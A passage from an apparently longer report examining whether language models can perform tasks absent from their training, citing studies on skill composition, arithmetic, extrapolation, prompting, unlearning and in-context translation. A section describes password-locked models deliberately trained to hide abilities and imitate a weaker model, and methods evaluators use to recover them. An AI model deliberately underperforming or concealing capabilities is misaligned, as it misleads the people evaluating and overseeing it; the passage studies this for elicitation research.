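Zhao and colleagues tested whether smaller models could learn from examples to combine skills. They divided the 101 skills of Skill-Mix by category into a training group of 53 literary and rhetorical skills and a held-out group of 48 others, including logic, common sense and reasoning about what other people think. GPT-4 wrote 13,957 short texts that used one, two or three skills. The texts with one skill covered both groups, but those with two or three used only the training group. The researchers fine-tuned two models on these texts and asked them to combine held-out skills. The table shows the percentage of answers that earned full marks.

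| Fine-tuning texts | Llama 2 (13 billion): 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | Mistral (7 billion): 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| One skill each | 5 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| One or two skills | 25 | 5 | 2 | 37 | 17 | 10 |
| One, two or three skills | 37 | 9 | 2 | 49 | 26 | 13 |

Training Llama on single skills raised its success at using one held-out skill from 46% to 87% but hardly changed its success at combining three. Training on combinations of other skills did raise it, so the models had learned something about combining skills that carried over to skills they had not been trained to combine. They also improved at combining more skills than any fine-tuning text contained, although their scores for five skills stayed low.

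The mix of examples mattered more than their number. In a test on all 101 skills, Llama did better after training on 8,000 texts, some of which combined three skills, than after training on about 10,000 texts with one or two. It earned full marks on 30% of three-skill combinations, compared with 17%, and on 11% of four-skill combinations, compared with 1%.

GPT-4 both wrote the fine-tuning texts and graded the answers, so it might have favoured models that imitated it. The improvement remained when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus graded the answers instead. The experiment still tests a mild kind of absence, because the pretraining data of both fine-tuned models probably included text about every skill, and may have included some of the tested combinations. Zhao and colleagues also describe the skills as closely related.

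### Arithmetic as a test of new cases

Arithmetic makes it easier to check what a model has seen, because researchers can search the training data for an exact problem. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The researchers searched for 2,000 three-digit addition problems and 2,000 three-digit subtraction problems from their test, each in two formats, and found 17 of the additions and 2 of the subtractions. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-3 answered 80.2% of the additions and 94.2% of the subtractions correctly, so exact matches could explain only about 1% of its correct additions. Its mistakes also looked like failed calculations, since it often failed to carry a 1.

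Yet GPT-3 had not learned addition the way a child does. It solved 100% of two-digit sums, 80.2% of three-digit sums, about 25% of four-digit sums and 9–10% of five-digit sums. Occasional slips cannot explain such a steep drop. If GPT-3 got each digit right independently, its three-digit score would imply about 93% accuracy per digit, and it would have solved about 69% of five-digit sums. It also solved only 21.3% of problems that combined operations on single digits, such as 9 × (7 + 5). Weak multiplication may explain part of that failure, since it got only 29.2% of two-digit products right.

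Models also tend to do better on problems whose numbers or other inputs are common in text. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that accuracy at arithmetic and at converting units of time correlates strongly with how often the inputs appear in text. GPT-3 generally did poorly on large numbers but could add 12345678 and 87654321, a pair that people like to write. A model can therefore solve a sum it has never seen and still do better when the numbers are familiar. However, *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) found that overlap between training and test questions did not affect its models' performance. The results may differ because those models had a dedicated set of arithmetic examples, whereas GPT-3 learned arithmetic from general text.

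Searching training data for exact test sums is more informative when the numbers are longer, because there are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers but 810 billion of six-digit numbers. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searched the public data from the later training stages of one model family and found 76 of 98 two-digit test sums. It found only one of 98 four-digit sums, 9999 + 1, and none of the six-digit sums. Memorization could therefore explain a good score on the two-digit sums much more easily than one on the six-digit sums, although the search did not cover pretraining data.

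A model can answer a new sum correctly without having learned a general rule for addition. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) examines how Gemma 2, a Google model with two billion weights, adds numbers of up to nine digits, and reports that the model had not learned general rules. A model that uses different methods for numbers of different lengths can solve many unseen sums but fail at a length that none of its methods fits.

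### Long chains of steps

A task that takes many steps is difficult even for a model that knows each step. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, that probability is 82% for 20 steps, 37% for 100 and less than 1% for 500. Long multiplication has this structure, as does dynamic programming, a method that builds the answer to a large problem from the answers to smaller ones. According to Zhao and colleagues, Dziri and colleagues used these two tasks to test whether language models can learn to combine skills.

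The same formula shows why such failures can disappear quickly. If the success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, the chance of finishing 500 steps rises from below 1% to 61%. The model now usually completes a task that it almost always failed before, without having learned any new kind of step. Checking its work would help further, because the formula treats every mistake as final.

Model size made a large difference in the published comparisons. The 13-billion-weight version of GPT-3 solved only half of two-digit additions and subtractions, while the full version, with 175 billion, solved nearly all of them. In Skill-Mix, the larger Llama 2 models generally combined skills better than the smaller ones. These models date from 2020 to 2023, so their failures are weak evidence about what current models cannot do. The more durable finding is that a model may have learned every part of a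 task and still fail at the whole. The models tested by Treutlein and colleagues, for example, failed when they had to apply one learned function to the result of another.

### Continuing beyond the range of the data

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied what simple networks made of ReLU units predict where they have no training examples. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. Its output is flat up to some point, then bends and follows a sloped straight line. A network adds up the outputs of many units, so far enough out in any direction, past all the bends, its prediction continues in a straight line.

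Xu and colleagues showed that a network's predictions start to follow a straight line soon after the training data end. They proved this for an idealised two-layer network of infinite width, trained by gradient descent. In experiments with ordinary networks of various sizes, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.99.

Suppose a network learns to square numbers from examples between 0 and 10, and beyond 10 it continues in a straight line with the curve's slope at that point, which is 20. For an input of 20 it outputs 100 + 20 × 10 = 300 instead of 400, and for an input of 100 it outputs 1,900 instead of 10,000. If the task had been to double numbers, the same inductive bias would have given the right answer however large the input.

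Even a linear task requires the right variety of examples. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised network learns a linear function correctly everywhere if the training data cover all directions from the origin. With three inputs, six well-chosen examples are enough, one pair of opposite points for each input. When the researchers restricted an input to positive values or held it constant in training, errors outside the data became much larger. A network can therefore fail on a case close to its examples if they don't vary in that direction, even when it is right about cases farther away. Xu and colleagues compare this to training on photographs in which camels appear only in deserts, so the network never has to distinguish the animal from the sand.

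A network's design affects what it can extrapolate. Networks whose units squared their inputs continued a quadratic curve correctly with two layers but not with four. Graph networks, which process points joined by links, such as towns joined by roads, give a more useful example. To find the shortest distance to a town, one can take the shortest distance to each neighbouring town, add the length of the road from there, and choose the smallest total. If the designer builds the step that chooses the smallest total into the network, the learned part only has to add, which is a linear task. Xu and colleagues found that suitably built networks made good predictions on graphs of sizes that they had not trained on, though the designer has to know which operation the task needs.

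These theorems do not apply directly to language models, which read numbers as strings of tokens, so a larger number usually means a longer text. But extrapolating to longer sums is a similar problem. Adding one column of digits involves 200 possible cases: ten upper digits, times ten lower digits, times two carries (0 or 1). Sums of up to five digits can include all 200. A 30-digit sum adds only more repetitions and the need to keep track of position, so a model fails on it only if it has not learned to repeat the step.

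*Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022) tested this case. It trained some models on 1,000 sums of one to five digits, gave GPT-3 four worked examples, and tested all the models on sums of up to 30 digits. GPT-3 did better on sums of both familiar and longer lengths when the examples broke the calculation into finer written steps. Written steps turn one long calculation into many short ones, each resembling the training examples (see "Prompts, examples and tools at the time of use").

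### When an absent case is within reach

Taken together, these results suggest that a model is most likely to handle something absent from its training when several conditions hold:

- It performs each component of the task reliably.
- It has practised combining components of a similar kind.
- The training examples vary in every respect that matters, so that the particular case is missing by chance.
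- The way in which the network continues a pattern suits the task.
- The task needs few dependent steps, or the model can write down and check its intermediate results.

No experiment has shown that these conditions are sufficient, and a model can sometimes succeed when one of them is not met. Most of them concern the parts of X, the variety of the surrounding examples and the design of the model, which is why checking whether the training data contains X does little to settle whether a model can do X.

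Whether a developer could hope to remove a subject depends partly on what the subject consists of. Removing an arbitrary fact from the training data takes away a component that the model needs. But if a subject consists of ordinary skills combined in an unusual way, removing every example of the combination leaves those skills in place. Security research is closer to the second case, because much of it uses the same programming knowledge that developers want their models to have.

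### The Novelty Horizon argument

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, defend a general version of the second premise. They argue that a language model can only recombine patterns in its training data or fill the gaps between them. On their definition, a task lies beyond the model's Novelty Horizon, so that the model cannot do it reliably, if it meets any one of three conditions:

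1. The answer lies outside the convex hull of the training data. The convex hull is the set of all points that one can reach by taking weighted averages of the training points. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, it is everything from 1 to 3.
2. The task requires causal reasoning that the statistical patterns learned from the data do not contain.
3. The task concerns events or information that first became available after the training data end.

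Kimuya and colleagues argue that bigger models, more data and better prompts cannot overcome this limit. They think a model would need a different design, such as one with a built-in causal model or a connection to a physical simulator.

The researchers tested the argument on one electrical experiment, a circuit in which diodes limit the voltage. They asked a GPT-5.2-class model to write programs that generate measurements from this experiment, giving it only the basic voltages and currents in one condition and the full procedure in the other. They then compared the generated measurements with real ones.

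Neither program produced realistic data. In the real experiment, the voltage and current sensors each add their own noise, so the measurements depart from the exact law relating them by about 0.006 ohms. In the first program's data, the departure was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, the size of a computer's rounding error, because the program had calculated one quantity from the other. The second program kept every voltage below 0.3 volts, too low for the diodes' effect to show, and produced far too many extreme values. Asking the model for numbers without a program also failed.

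The experiment gives good reason not to accept a model's invented measurements as evidence about the physical world, but much weaker support for a general limit on what models can do. The researchers judged from the contents of standard textbooks that the task lay outside the training data, and did not search the data itself. They also tested only one circuit and a few prompts. Adding separate noise to two simulated sensors is routine programming, so a more specific request might well have removed the most obvious error.

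Kimuya and colleagues first define the range of the training data as the set of points that occur in it with a frequency above zero. This excludes almost every long text. If a writer has only ten sensible choices for each word, there are 10²⁰ possible sentences of 20 words, and a training set of 10¹³ tokens can contain at most one in ten million of them. A model that writes a sensible sentence of that length will therefore usually write one that is not in its training data, so a text's absence from the data does not by itself prevent a model from writing it.

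The definition widens the range to the convex hull, which would solve this problem if the hull contained the new sentences that models write. That depends on how one turns a text into a point. Suppose one represents each text as a row of zeros and ones, in which a one marks the token at each position. A weighted average of two different texts has a fraction wherever they differ, but an actual text has only zeros and ones. No unseen text is therefore in the convex hull of seen texts of the same length, and the first condition would rule out every new sentence. If one recorded only a text's length and its number of commas, the hull would contain nearly everything. The definition mentions token embeddings and other features as possible representations but does not choose one, so nobody can determine in advance whether a task lies beyond the horizon.

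Kimuya and colleagues justify the first condition by saying that a statistical interpolator cannot extrapolate. Xu and colleagues' network is a counterexample to this general claim, because it learns a linear function from a handful of points and then computes it correctly at any distance outside their convex hull. This shows that training on a limited range does not rule out extrapolation, though it does not prove that language models extrapolate well, since they are a different kind of network.

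The third condition is sound for arbitrary facts, such as next week's lottery numbers, but it is too broad. Nobody can observe the time of a future eclipse until it happens, yet astronomers can calculate it from old data. The second condition could describe a real weakness, but applying it requires a way to establish which causal relations a model has learned without relying on its failures. Kimuya and colleagues also require any claim that a model has crossed the horizon to include evidence of a change in design, and they would not accept better scores on tasks inside the horizon. Since they leave the boundary unclear, a defender could always reclassify a task as inside the horizon after a model succeeds at it.

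### Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because of the model's ability to attack computer systems. Anthropic reportedly said that it had not explicitly trained the model for this ability, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, a dangerous skill appeared in a leading model as a by-product of skills the developer wanted.

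A rival explanation is that Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train the model on security tasks. These tasks suit reinforcement learning because checking whether an attempt worked is much easier than making one that works. A company that already tests its models for this ability has some of the environments that the training would need. The uneven gains give this explanation some support. They were reportedly very large in security, substantial in software engineering and smaller in most other areas, whereas a larger pretraining run tends to bring modest gains in all areas. This explanation is conjecture from outside the company, and it conflicts with what Anthropic reportedly said.

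Composition can also produce uneven gains, so they are not conclusive evidence. Suppose that a security task requires five skills in succession, and that a new model raises the success rate of each from 70% to 90%. The chance of completing the whole task rises from 0.7⁵, or 17%, to 0.9⁵, or 59%. Success on the security task could therefore more than triple while each skill improves only moderately, even if the training included no security tasks.

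Anthropic's reported statement refers only to what was "explicitly trained", so it could be true even if the training covered much of the skill. A large body of training text and code almost certainly includes material about security. Training a model to find and fix bugs also develops skills useful for security, even if nobody labels it security training. If the model learned much of the skill in these ways, the statement would support the view that a model can combine trained skills into an ability nobody aimed for, but not the stronger view that the ability came from training without relevant content.

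Outsiders with access to the model can compare its performance on security with its performance on related programming tasks, but they cannot tell from its behaviour alone which tasks it trained on. For that, they would need either a list of the training environments or tests of the model before and after each stage of training. The most direct evidence would come from a second version trained in the same way but without any security tasks. Independent researchers could run a smaller version of this experiment by training an open model on general programming, with security exercises removed, and measuring whether its security skill still improves. A positive result would show that a model can gain security skill in the way Anthropic reportedly described, but not that Mythos Preview did.

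## Prompts, examples and tools at the time of use

The claim's third premise is that a model cannot do in use what it did not learn in training. A better prompt often turns a failure into a success, either by eliciting a latent ability or by supplying information that the model lacked. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, illustrate the difference with the translation of single words from French to English. A prompt to imitate a professional translator can only bring out French that the model already knows, whereas a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary supplies the answers. They would credit the model with the ability if the translator prompt worked, but not if the model needed the dictionary.

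A prompt counts against the third premise only if it supplies something the model lacks. If it instead elicits a latent ability, the model acquired that ability in training and earlier tests missed it.

### How a prompt brings out an ability

A model's weights stay fixed during use, so a prompt works only by changing the text from which the model predicts the next token. It can make the model more likely to continue with a careful solution than a quick guess, or to give the answer in a format that the evaluator's program can parse. It can also lead the model to write out intermediate steps, which helps because the model does a limited amount of computation for each token and can use each written step as input for later steps.

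Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, produced large gains in accuracy by adding "Let's think step by step" after each question. The model wrote out its reasoning. They then gave that reasoning back to the model, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the answer from what came next. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

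| Task | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems with several steps (MultiArith) | 17.7 | 78.7 |
| Harder school mathematics (GSM8K) | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| Joining the last letters of four words | 0.2 | 57.6 |
| Simple arithmetic problems (SingleEq) | 74.6 | 78.0 |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 68.8 | 64.6 |

The sentence was the same for every question and contained no mathematics, so it cannot have supplied the answers. Eight examples that gave only questions and answers contained more information about the task than the sentence did, but they raised the MultiArith score to 33.8%. Eight examples that also showed the steps raised it to 93.0%. The sentence helped little or not at all on tasks that did not need several steps of calculation.

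Some apparent gains came from the format alone. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the added sentence raised the score from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when Kojima and colleagues replaced the phrase that asks for the final answer with "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without reasoning. A score of 12.7% is far below chance, so the model had probably been giving answers in a form that the scoring program could not read. On MultiArith, the same change raised the score without reasoning only from 17.7% to 22.7%, so the gain from the added sentence there was mostly real.

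Asking for more reasoning does not always help. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that standard prompts understated the ability of large models on 7.7% of benchmark problems. On these problems, large models did worse than small ones with standard prompts but better when the prompt asked for brief answers.

Rewording a question can also change whether a model answers it correctly. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) counts how often a model answers at least one paraphrase correctly after getting the original question wrong. The gap between this best-case score and the model's consistent performance was widest for models of middling strength and narrower, but still present, for stronger ones. The paper treats the best-case score as a sign of latent knowledge, but luck can inflate it. A model that guesses at random among four options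 has a 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%, chance of getting at least one of ten paraphrases right. An evaluator therefore has to compare the best-case score with the score expected from guessing.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not yet reach

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) observed an ability that had developed inside a model but did not yet show in its output. They trained small image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the training data did not contain. They gave the instructions as numbers for colour and size, and a separate classifier judged the pictures.

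With ordinary instructions, some of the five training runs produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, while others never did so reliably. The researchers then tried two other methods on copies of the models saved during training. In one, they strengthened the component of the model's internal activations that represents blue. In the other, they exaggerated the instruction, for example by changing the red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). Both methods worked in every run from about 6,000 steps.

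Strengthening blue inside the model failed on copies saved earlier in training, so this intervention could not produce small blue circles by itself. It began to work only when something changed in the model at about 6,000 steps. Park and colleagues suggest that the model had by then learned to vary colour and size separately, and that the rest of training mainly connected the instructions to this ability. When they transplanted the part that reads instructions from a finished, successful model into earlier copies, ordinary instructions began to work at about the same point as the other two methods.

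The researchers found a more lasting gap between what a model could do and what prompts elicited when they used photographs of celebrities. They left women wearing hats out of the training data, and even after two million training steps the model did not reliably produce them when prompted. From about 500,000 steps, however, the researchers could get it to do so by intervening on its activations. An evaluator using only ordinary prompts would have wrongly concluded that the model could not produce a combination absent from its training data. The experiments used small models and simple concepts, and they do not show how often large language models have abilities that ordinary prompts fail to elicit.

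### Password-locked models

An evaluator who fails to elicit an ability from an ordinary language model cannot tell whether the method was too weak or the model lacked the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They fine-tuned a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password and compared the results with the model's performance with it.

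The hidden abilities included writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining faults in code and answering multiple-choice questions. For the programming and mathematics tasks, the locked model had seven billion weights and imitated a model with one billion. The researchers tried to unlock it by fine-tuning it on correct answers, mostly written by GPT-4.

When answers were long, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains less information and is easier to memorise. Examples from one area of mathematics unlocked performance in the others. Unlocking also spread between programming and mathematics, even when the researchers had locked the two with different passwords.

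Fine-tuning failed or fell short in several cases:

- When the example answers came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model did better than Llama but often far worse than it did with the password, however many examples the researchers used.
- Explanations of faulty code never reached the level that the password produced when the researchers fine-tuned the model on reference explanations. Examples of the locked model's own good answers did bring it close to that level, but an evaluator who does not know the password would not have them.
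- Training on examples from a subject outside the locked set was not very effective.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning in which the only feedback was whether each answer was correct. In one method, the model made 640 attempts in each round and trained on the best 64, for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the ability to program and to explain faults in code, but it worked poorly for mathematics. The locked model imitated a weak model that almost never solved a mathematics problem. If only one attempt in a thousand is correct, a round of 640 usually contains no correct answers for the model to learn from.

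These results probably overstate how easily an evaluator could find an ability that nobody had hidden on purpose. The researchers had trained the strong behaviour directly, so it may have been unusually easy to bring out. Small models trained from scratch to be locked took two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterwards. The researchers also did not try to protect the lock against fine-tuning.

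One example cannot teach a model to program, so a large gain after one example is good evidence that the ability was already there. The inference is less clear after several hundred examples. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of how much a model learns in fine-tuning. The model predicts the training answers one at a time and learns from each before predicting the next. Its total error in bits, minus the error that remains under the finished model, measures how much general structure it has learned from the data.

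Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no answers, each of which takes one bit to encode if the model is guessing. If the model can predict the rest correctly after seeing two, it has taken about 2 bits from the data, and most of the ability must have come from elsewhere. If it has to see 500 first, it may have taken up to 500 bits. If the answers are random, each still takes one bit after training, so the measured amount taken from the data is about zero.

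Even a few examples need care, because a single one can convey a lot of information. If a model can use 1,024 ciphers, one example may reveal which one is in use, removing 10 bits of uncertainty. The example identifies the cipher, but the model could already use it.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes another check, fine-tuning only a random fraction of a model's weights on examples of the behaviour. The researchers divide the model's score after this training by its score after fine-tuning all the weights, then compare the ratio with that of similar models they believe lack the behaviour. They expect the ratio to be higher for a model with the hidden behaviour, because it has less to learn.

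### Learning a language from the prompt

Kalamang is a Papuan language with almost no presence on the web. In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues used it to test in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from its prompt with no change to its weights. They gave models a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences, and asked them to translate between Kalamang and English. The results suggested that a model could learn to translate a new language from a book in its prompt.

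The book contains both grammar explanations and translated examples, and the original test did not separate their effects. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated them in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* by splitting the book into two parts. They tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 100 sentences and scored the translations with chrF++, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with a human translation.

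| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Translated sentences and words from the book | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The rest of the book, mainly explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentences | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The translated examples accounted for most of the improvement, although they made up less than a fifth of the book. When Aycock and colleagues used them with word-by-word notes, the score for translating into Kalamang rose to 33.7, only 0.7 below the score with the whole book. The explanations alone also gave better scores than no material from the book, but in a statistical analysis, scores across all the prompts rose with the number of words from the test sentences that the prompt contained. A short prompt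 with examples chosen to match the words in each test sentence scored 38.9 into Kalamang, higher than the prompt with the whole book.

The model could make some use of grammar. When asked to tell real Kalamang sentences from versions with the words rearranged, it did best with both the book's examples and a summary of the language's main features, such as its word order. Its failure to use explanations may therefore be specific to translation, or to the way a book for linguists presents them.

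The low scores without any material matter as much to the third premise as the gains do, because they indicate that the model knew little or no Kalamang beforehand and that the prompt must have supplied most of what it used. Aycock and colleagues also fine-tuned a small translation model on the book's example sentences. The fine-tuned model scored 34.2 into Kalamang and 28.6 into English, while Gemini scored 26.6 and 33.1 with the same sentences in its prompt. Putting the information in the prompt worked about as well as putting it in another model's weights, though neither method produced good translations.

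Training can also make a model better at using the material in its prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3 with four billion weights to translate, using prompts that contained dictionary entries, example sentences and passages of grammar. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding translations that were close to the correct one. They tested the model on five languages that this training had not included. With the supplied material, it scored an average of 27 on a similar measure of closeness, compared with 18 for the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct translations lowered the score to 9, although it worked better than reinforcement learning for the training languages.

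The gain depended on the material in the prompt. For English to Kalamang, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 34.6 with all the material and 16.9 with none. Šnajdr and colleagues also trained further versions, each with one kind of material left out of both training and testing. The score was 33.2 without the grammar, 27.3 without the example sentences and 26.3 without the dictionary, so the grammar again contributed least. The model had learned the skill of using a dictionary and examples, but it still needed the prompt for facts about Kalamang.

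"Unseen" in this experiment means absent from the reinforcement learning. One of the five languages is Guarani, which Aycock and colleagues treat as present in models' training data, so Kalamang is the clearer test of the third premise.

### Removed knowledge that returns through the prompt

Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a model after training. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that unlearning cannot guarantee that a model is unable to do something, because a user can put the knowledge back through the prompt. They call this ununlearning. Their argument applies equally to models that never had the knowledge, since unlearning can at best make a model behave as though it had never trained on the material.

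The main example from Shumailov and colleagues concerns animals. A model has learned that a tiger is a big, striped cat and that a zebra is big and striped. The developer removes every trace of tigers but keeps the ideas "big", "striped" and "cat", which the model uses for other purposes. A user can still get the model to reason about tigers by describing a big, striped cat, under any name. Removing the component ideas as well would damage the model's knowledge of zebras. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a developer also needs to filter the model's inputs and outputs, and they expect such filters to have limits too.

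*UnUnlearning* argues this but reports no experiments. How much it matters for safety depends on how much the user has to supply. If the model can work out a long procedure from a one-line definition, removing the definition achieves little. If the user has to paste in the whole procedure, the model adds much less to what the user already had. The tiger is an easy case because a short description contains everything that is missing.

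Two studies of unlearning seem to show the opposite. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) tested a model with six billion weights after unlearning had cut its score by 78.9 points, to zero. Five examples of the forgotten material in the prompt raised the score only to 0.01. But the examples appear to have been other items of the same kind, not the answers to the questions. If so, the experiment shows that a few reminders could not elicit the knowledge, but it did not test whether the model could use answers supplied in the prompt.

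*Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) reports that existing unlearning methods can interfere with a model's use of the forgotten knowledge even when a prompt supplies it. The paper treats this as an unwanted side effect, although a developer who wants to keep the knowledge out of use might welcome it. Unlearning can train a model to handle a subject badly, whereas leaving the subject out of pretraining does not in itself train the model to ignore a document about it. "Removing a subject on purpose" covers how well filtered models use supplied text.

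### Search, tools and longer reasoning

A search engine lets a model find missing information without the user having to know what to supply. It helps only if the model searches for the right thing, finds it, and uses it correctly. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the last step separately by putting everything the model needed in the prompt. Experts wrote 500 sets of material, with 1,899 tasks based on them. They invented some of the content (such as a fictional country's legal system), altered some real facts and definitions, and took the rest from obscure or very recent sources.

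A model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks without the supplied material. With it, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The average fell to 11.8% on tasks that required the model to find a pattern in data or work within a simulated environment. A large share of the failures came from models ignoring information in the material.

GPT-5.1 solved hundreds of tasks that depended on information almost certainly absent from its training, which is evidence against the third premise. But it often failed even though the prompt contained the necessary documents, so a search engine could not have improved the score much by finding more. If the model had relied on a search that found the necessary documents 80% of the time, and used them no better, its score would have fallen to about 19%.

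*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) investigated the cause of these failures and traced 95.5% of the requirements in the marking criteria to the task or the supplied material, where most were stated explicitly. Twelve existing methods for helping models use such material worked little better than giving them all of it. The models' main difficulty was therefore noticing and following the requirements in the material. The CL-bench results are for models available at the start of 2026, and newer ones may do considerably better.

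Other tools do part of the work for the model. A model that cannot multiply large numbers can use a calculator to solve a problem that requires it, but it still has to recognise that the problem calls for multiplication and enter the right numbers. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their password experiments do not measure gains from such tools, so an evaluator has to test a model together with the tools its users will have.

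Longer reasoning differs from search and calculators because the model itself writes the extra text. It can help the model recall stored facts, as Calderon and colleagues found, and combine them, but it adds no outside information. All the models in the main CL-bench comparison used extended reasoning, yet they still needed the supplied material to learn the laws of an invented country.

### A test that separates eliciting from supplying

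To find out why a prompt works, an evaluator can change the information in it while keeping its form the same. For Kalamang, this means preparing several prompts of equal length and identical layout. One contains the real word list, and another pairs each Kalamang word with the meaning of a different word. The evaluator also runs the test with no list. The total gain then has two parts:

gain from form = score with shuffled list − score with no list

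gain from information = score with real list − score with shuffled list

Suppose the scores are 11 with no list, 14 with the shuffled list and 29 with the real one. The form of the prompt accounts for 3 points and the information accounts for 15. The form may help by showing the model what kind of answer to give. The false meanings in the shuffled list may mislead a model that already knows some of the language, which would make the information look more important than it is. Testing the model with a list of words from an unrelated language, in the same layout, helps check for this.

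An evaluator can learn even more by changing the meanings of words consistently throughout the prompt. In Kalamang, for example, *bal* means "dog" and *sor* means "fish". If the evaluator swaps these meanings and the model swaps the animals in its translations, it is using the supplied information. If it still translates *bal* as "dog", it is relying on what it learned in training. The evaluator needs to test many such words, because a model might get a single sentence right by guessing what is plausible.

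A prompt can include examples of a task, such as several film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", before a new review to classify. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) replaced the correct labels in such examples with random ones and found that performance fell only slightly, although models did much better with examples than without them. The examples therefore helped mostly by showing the model which task to perform, which elicited an ability it already had.

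*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) qualified this result. Larger models did better than smaller ones with correct labels but not with random ones, so correct labels mattered more as models grew. The paper also replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, so that a model had to learn from the examples what each one meant. Performance on this task also improved with larger models and more examples, especially when the task was simpler.

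A model that succeeds with arbitrary labels may still be learning less than it appears to. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024) suggests that a model can judge a review as positive in the usual way and then look up which symbol the examples attach to positive reviews, so that only the symbol is new to it. In the paper's experiments with mathematical functions, models fitted the examples with the kinds of function they had met in pretraining. A model pretrained only on straight lines, for instance, would fit a straight line to points from a curve. This supports a weaker version of the third premise, in which a prompt can supply new facts and labels but the model still has to process them with methods it learned in training. "Models trained only on old text" describes a harder case, in which a model with no modern training data writes Python from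 examples in its prompt.

The test has three main outcomes, which affect the claim differently. If the gain remains after the evaluator removes the information, the model already had the ability but hadn't shown it. The model must have learned it, so either its training covered X after all or the second premise is false. In both cases, the model failed earlier because of a flaw in the earlier test.

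If the gain disappears when the information is removed, the model lacked X and the prompt supplied it. The third premise then fails for that model, and anyone who claims it cannot do X has to specify what its users can put in the prompt and what it can look up.

If supplying the correct information does not help, the claim still holds for the prompt and model tested. The failure may not last, because a model can get better at using supplied material without learning anything about the subject. Šnajdr and colleagues trained a model using reinforcement learning that included no Kalamang, yet its score for translating into Kalamang with the same material in the prompt rose from 25.6 to 34.6.

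## Reinforcement learning and search without examples

Pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning use text that exists before training begins, so a developer can search it for a given subject. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies tasks and a way to score answers, and the model learns from text it writes itself. The model can therefore practise a method thousands of times even if that method appears in none of the documents the developer collected.

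### One round of training

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained a version of Qwen2.5 with seven billion weights on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems. With GRPO, a widely used algorithm, one round of this training goes as follows:

1. The training program draws 128 problems.
2. The model writes eight attempts at each problem, or 1,024 in all. It chooses each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
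3. A checking program compares each final answer with the known one and gives the attempt a score of 1 or 0.
4. The training program subtracts from each score the average for the eight attempts at that problem, then divides by their standard deviation.
5. It adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive result more probable and attempts with a negative result less probable.
6. The adjusted model writes the attempts for the next round.

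If two of the eight attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem in that round.

At this rate, 450 rounds produce about 460,000 attempts. A list of the training documents would contain 2,000 problems with their answers, but not the methods the model tried or which ones earned a reward. To know what such a model practised, one would need the starting model, the tasks, the scoring rule and a record of the attempts.

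### Starting without human examples

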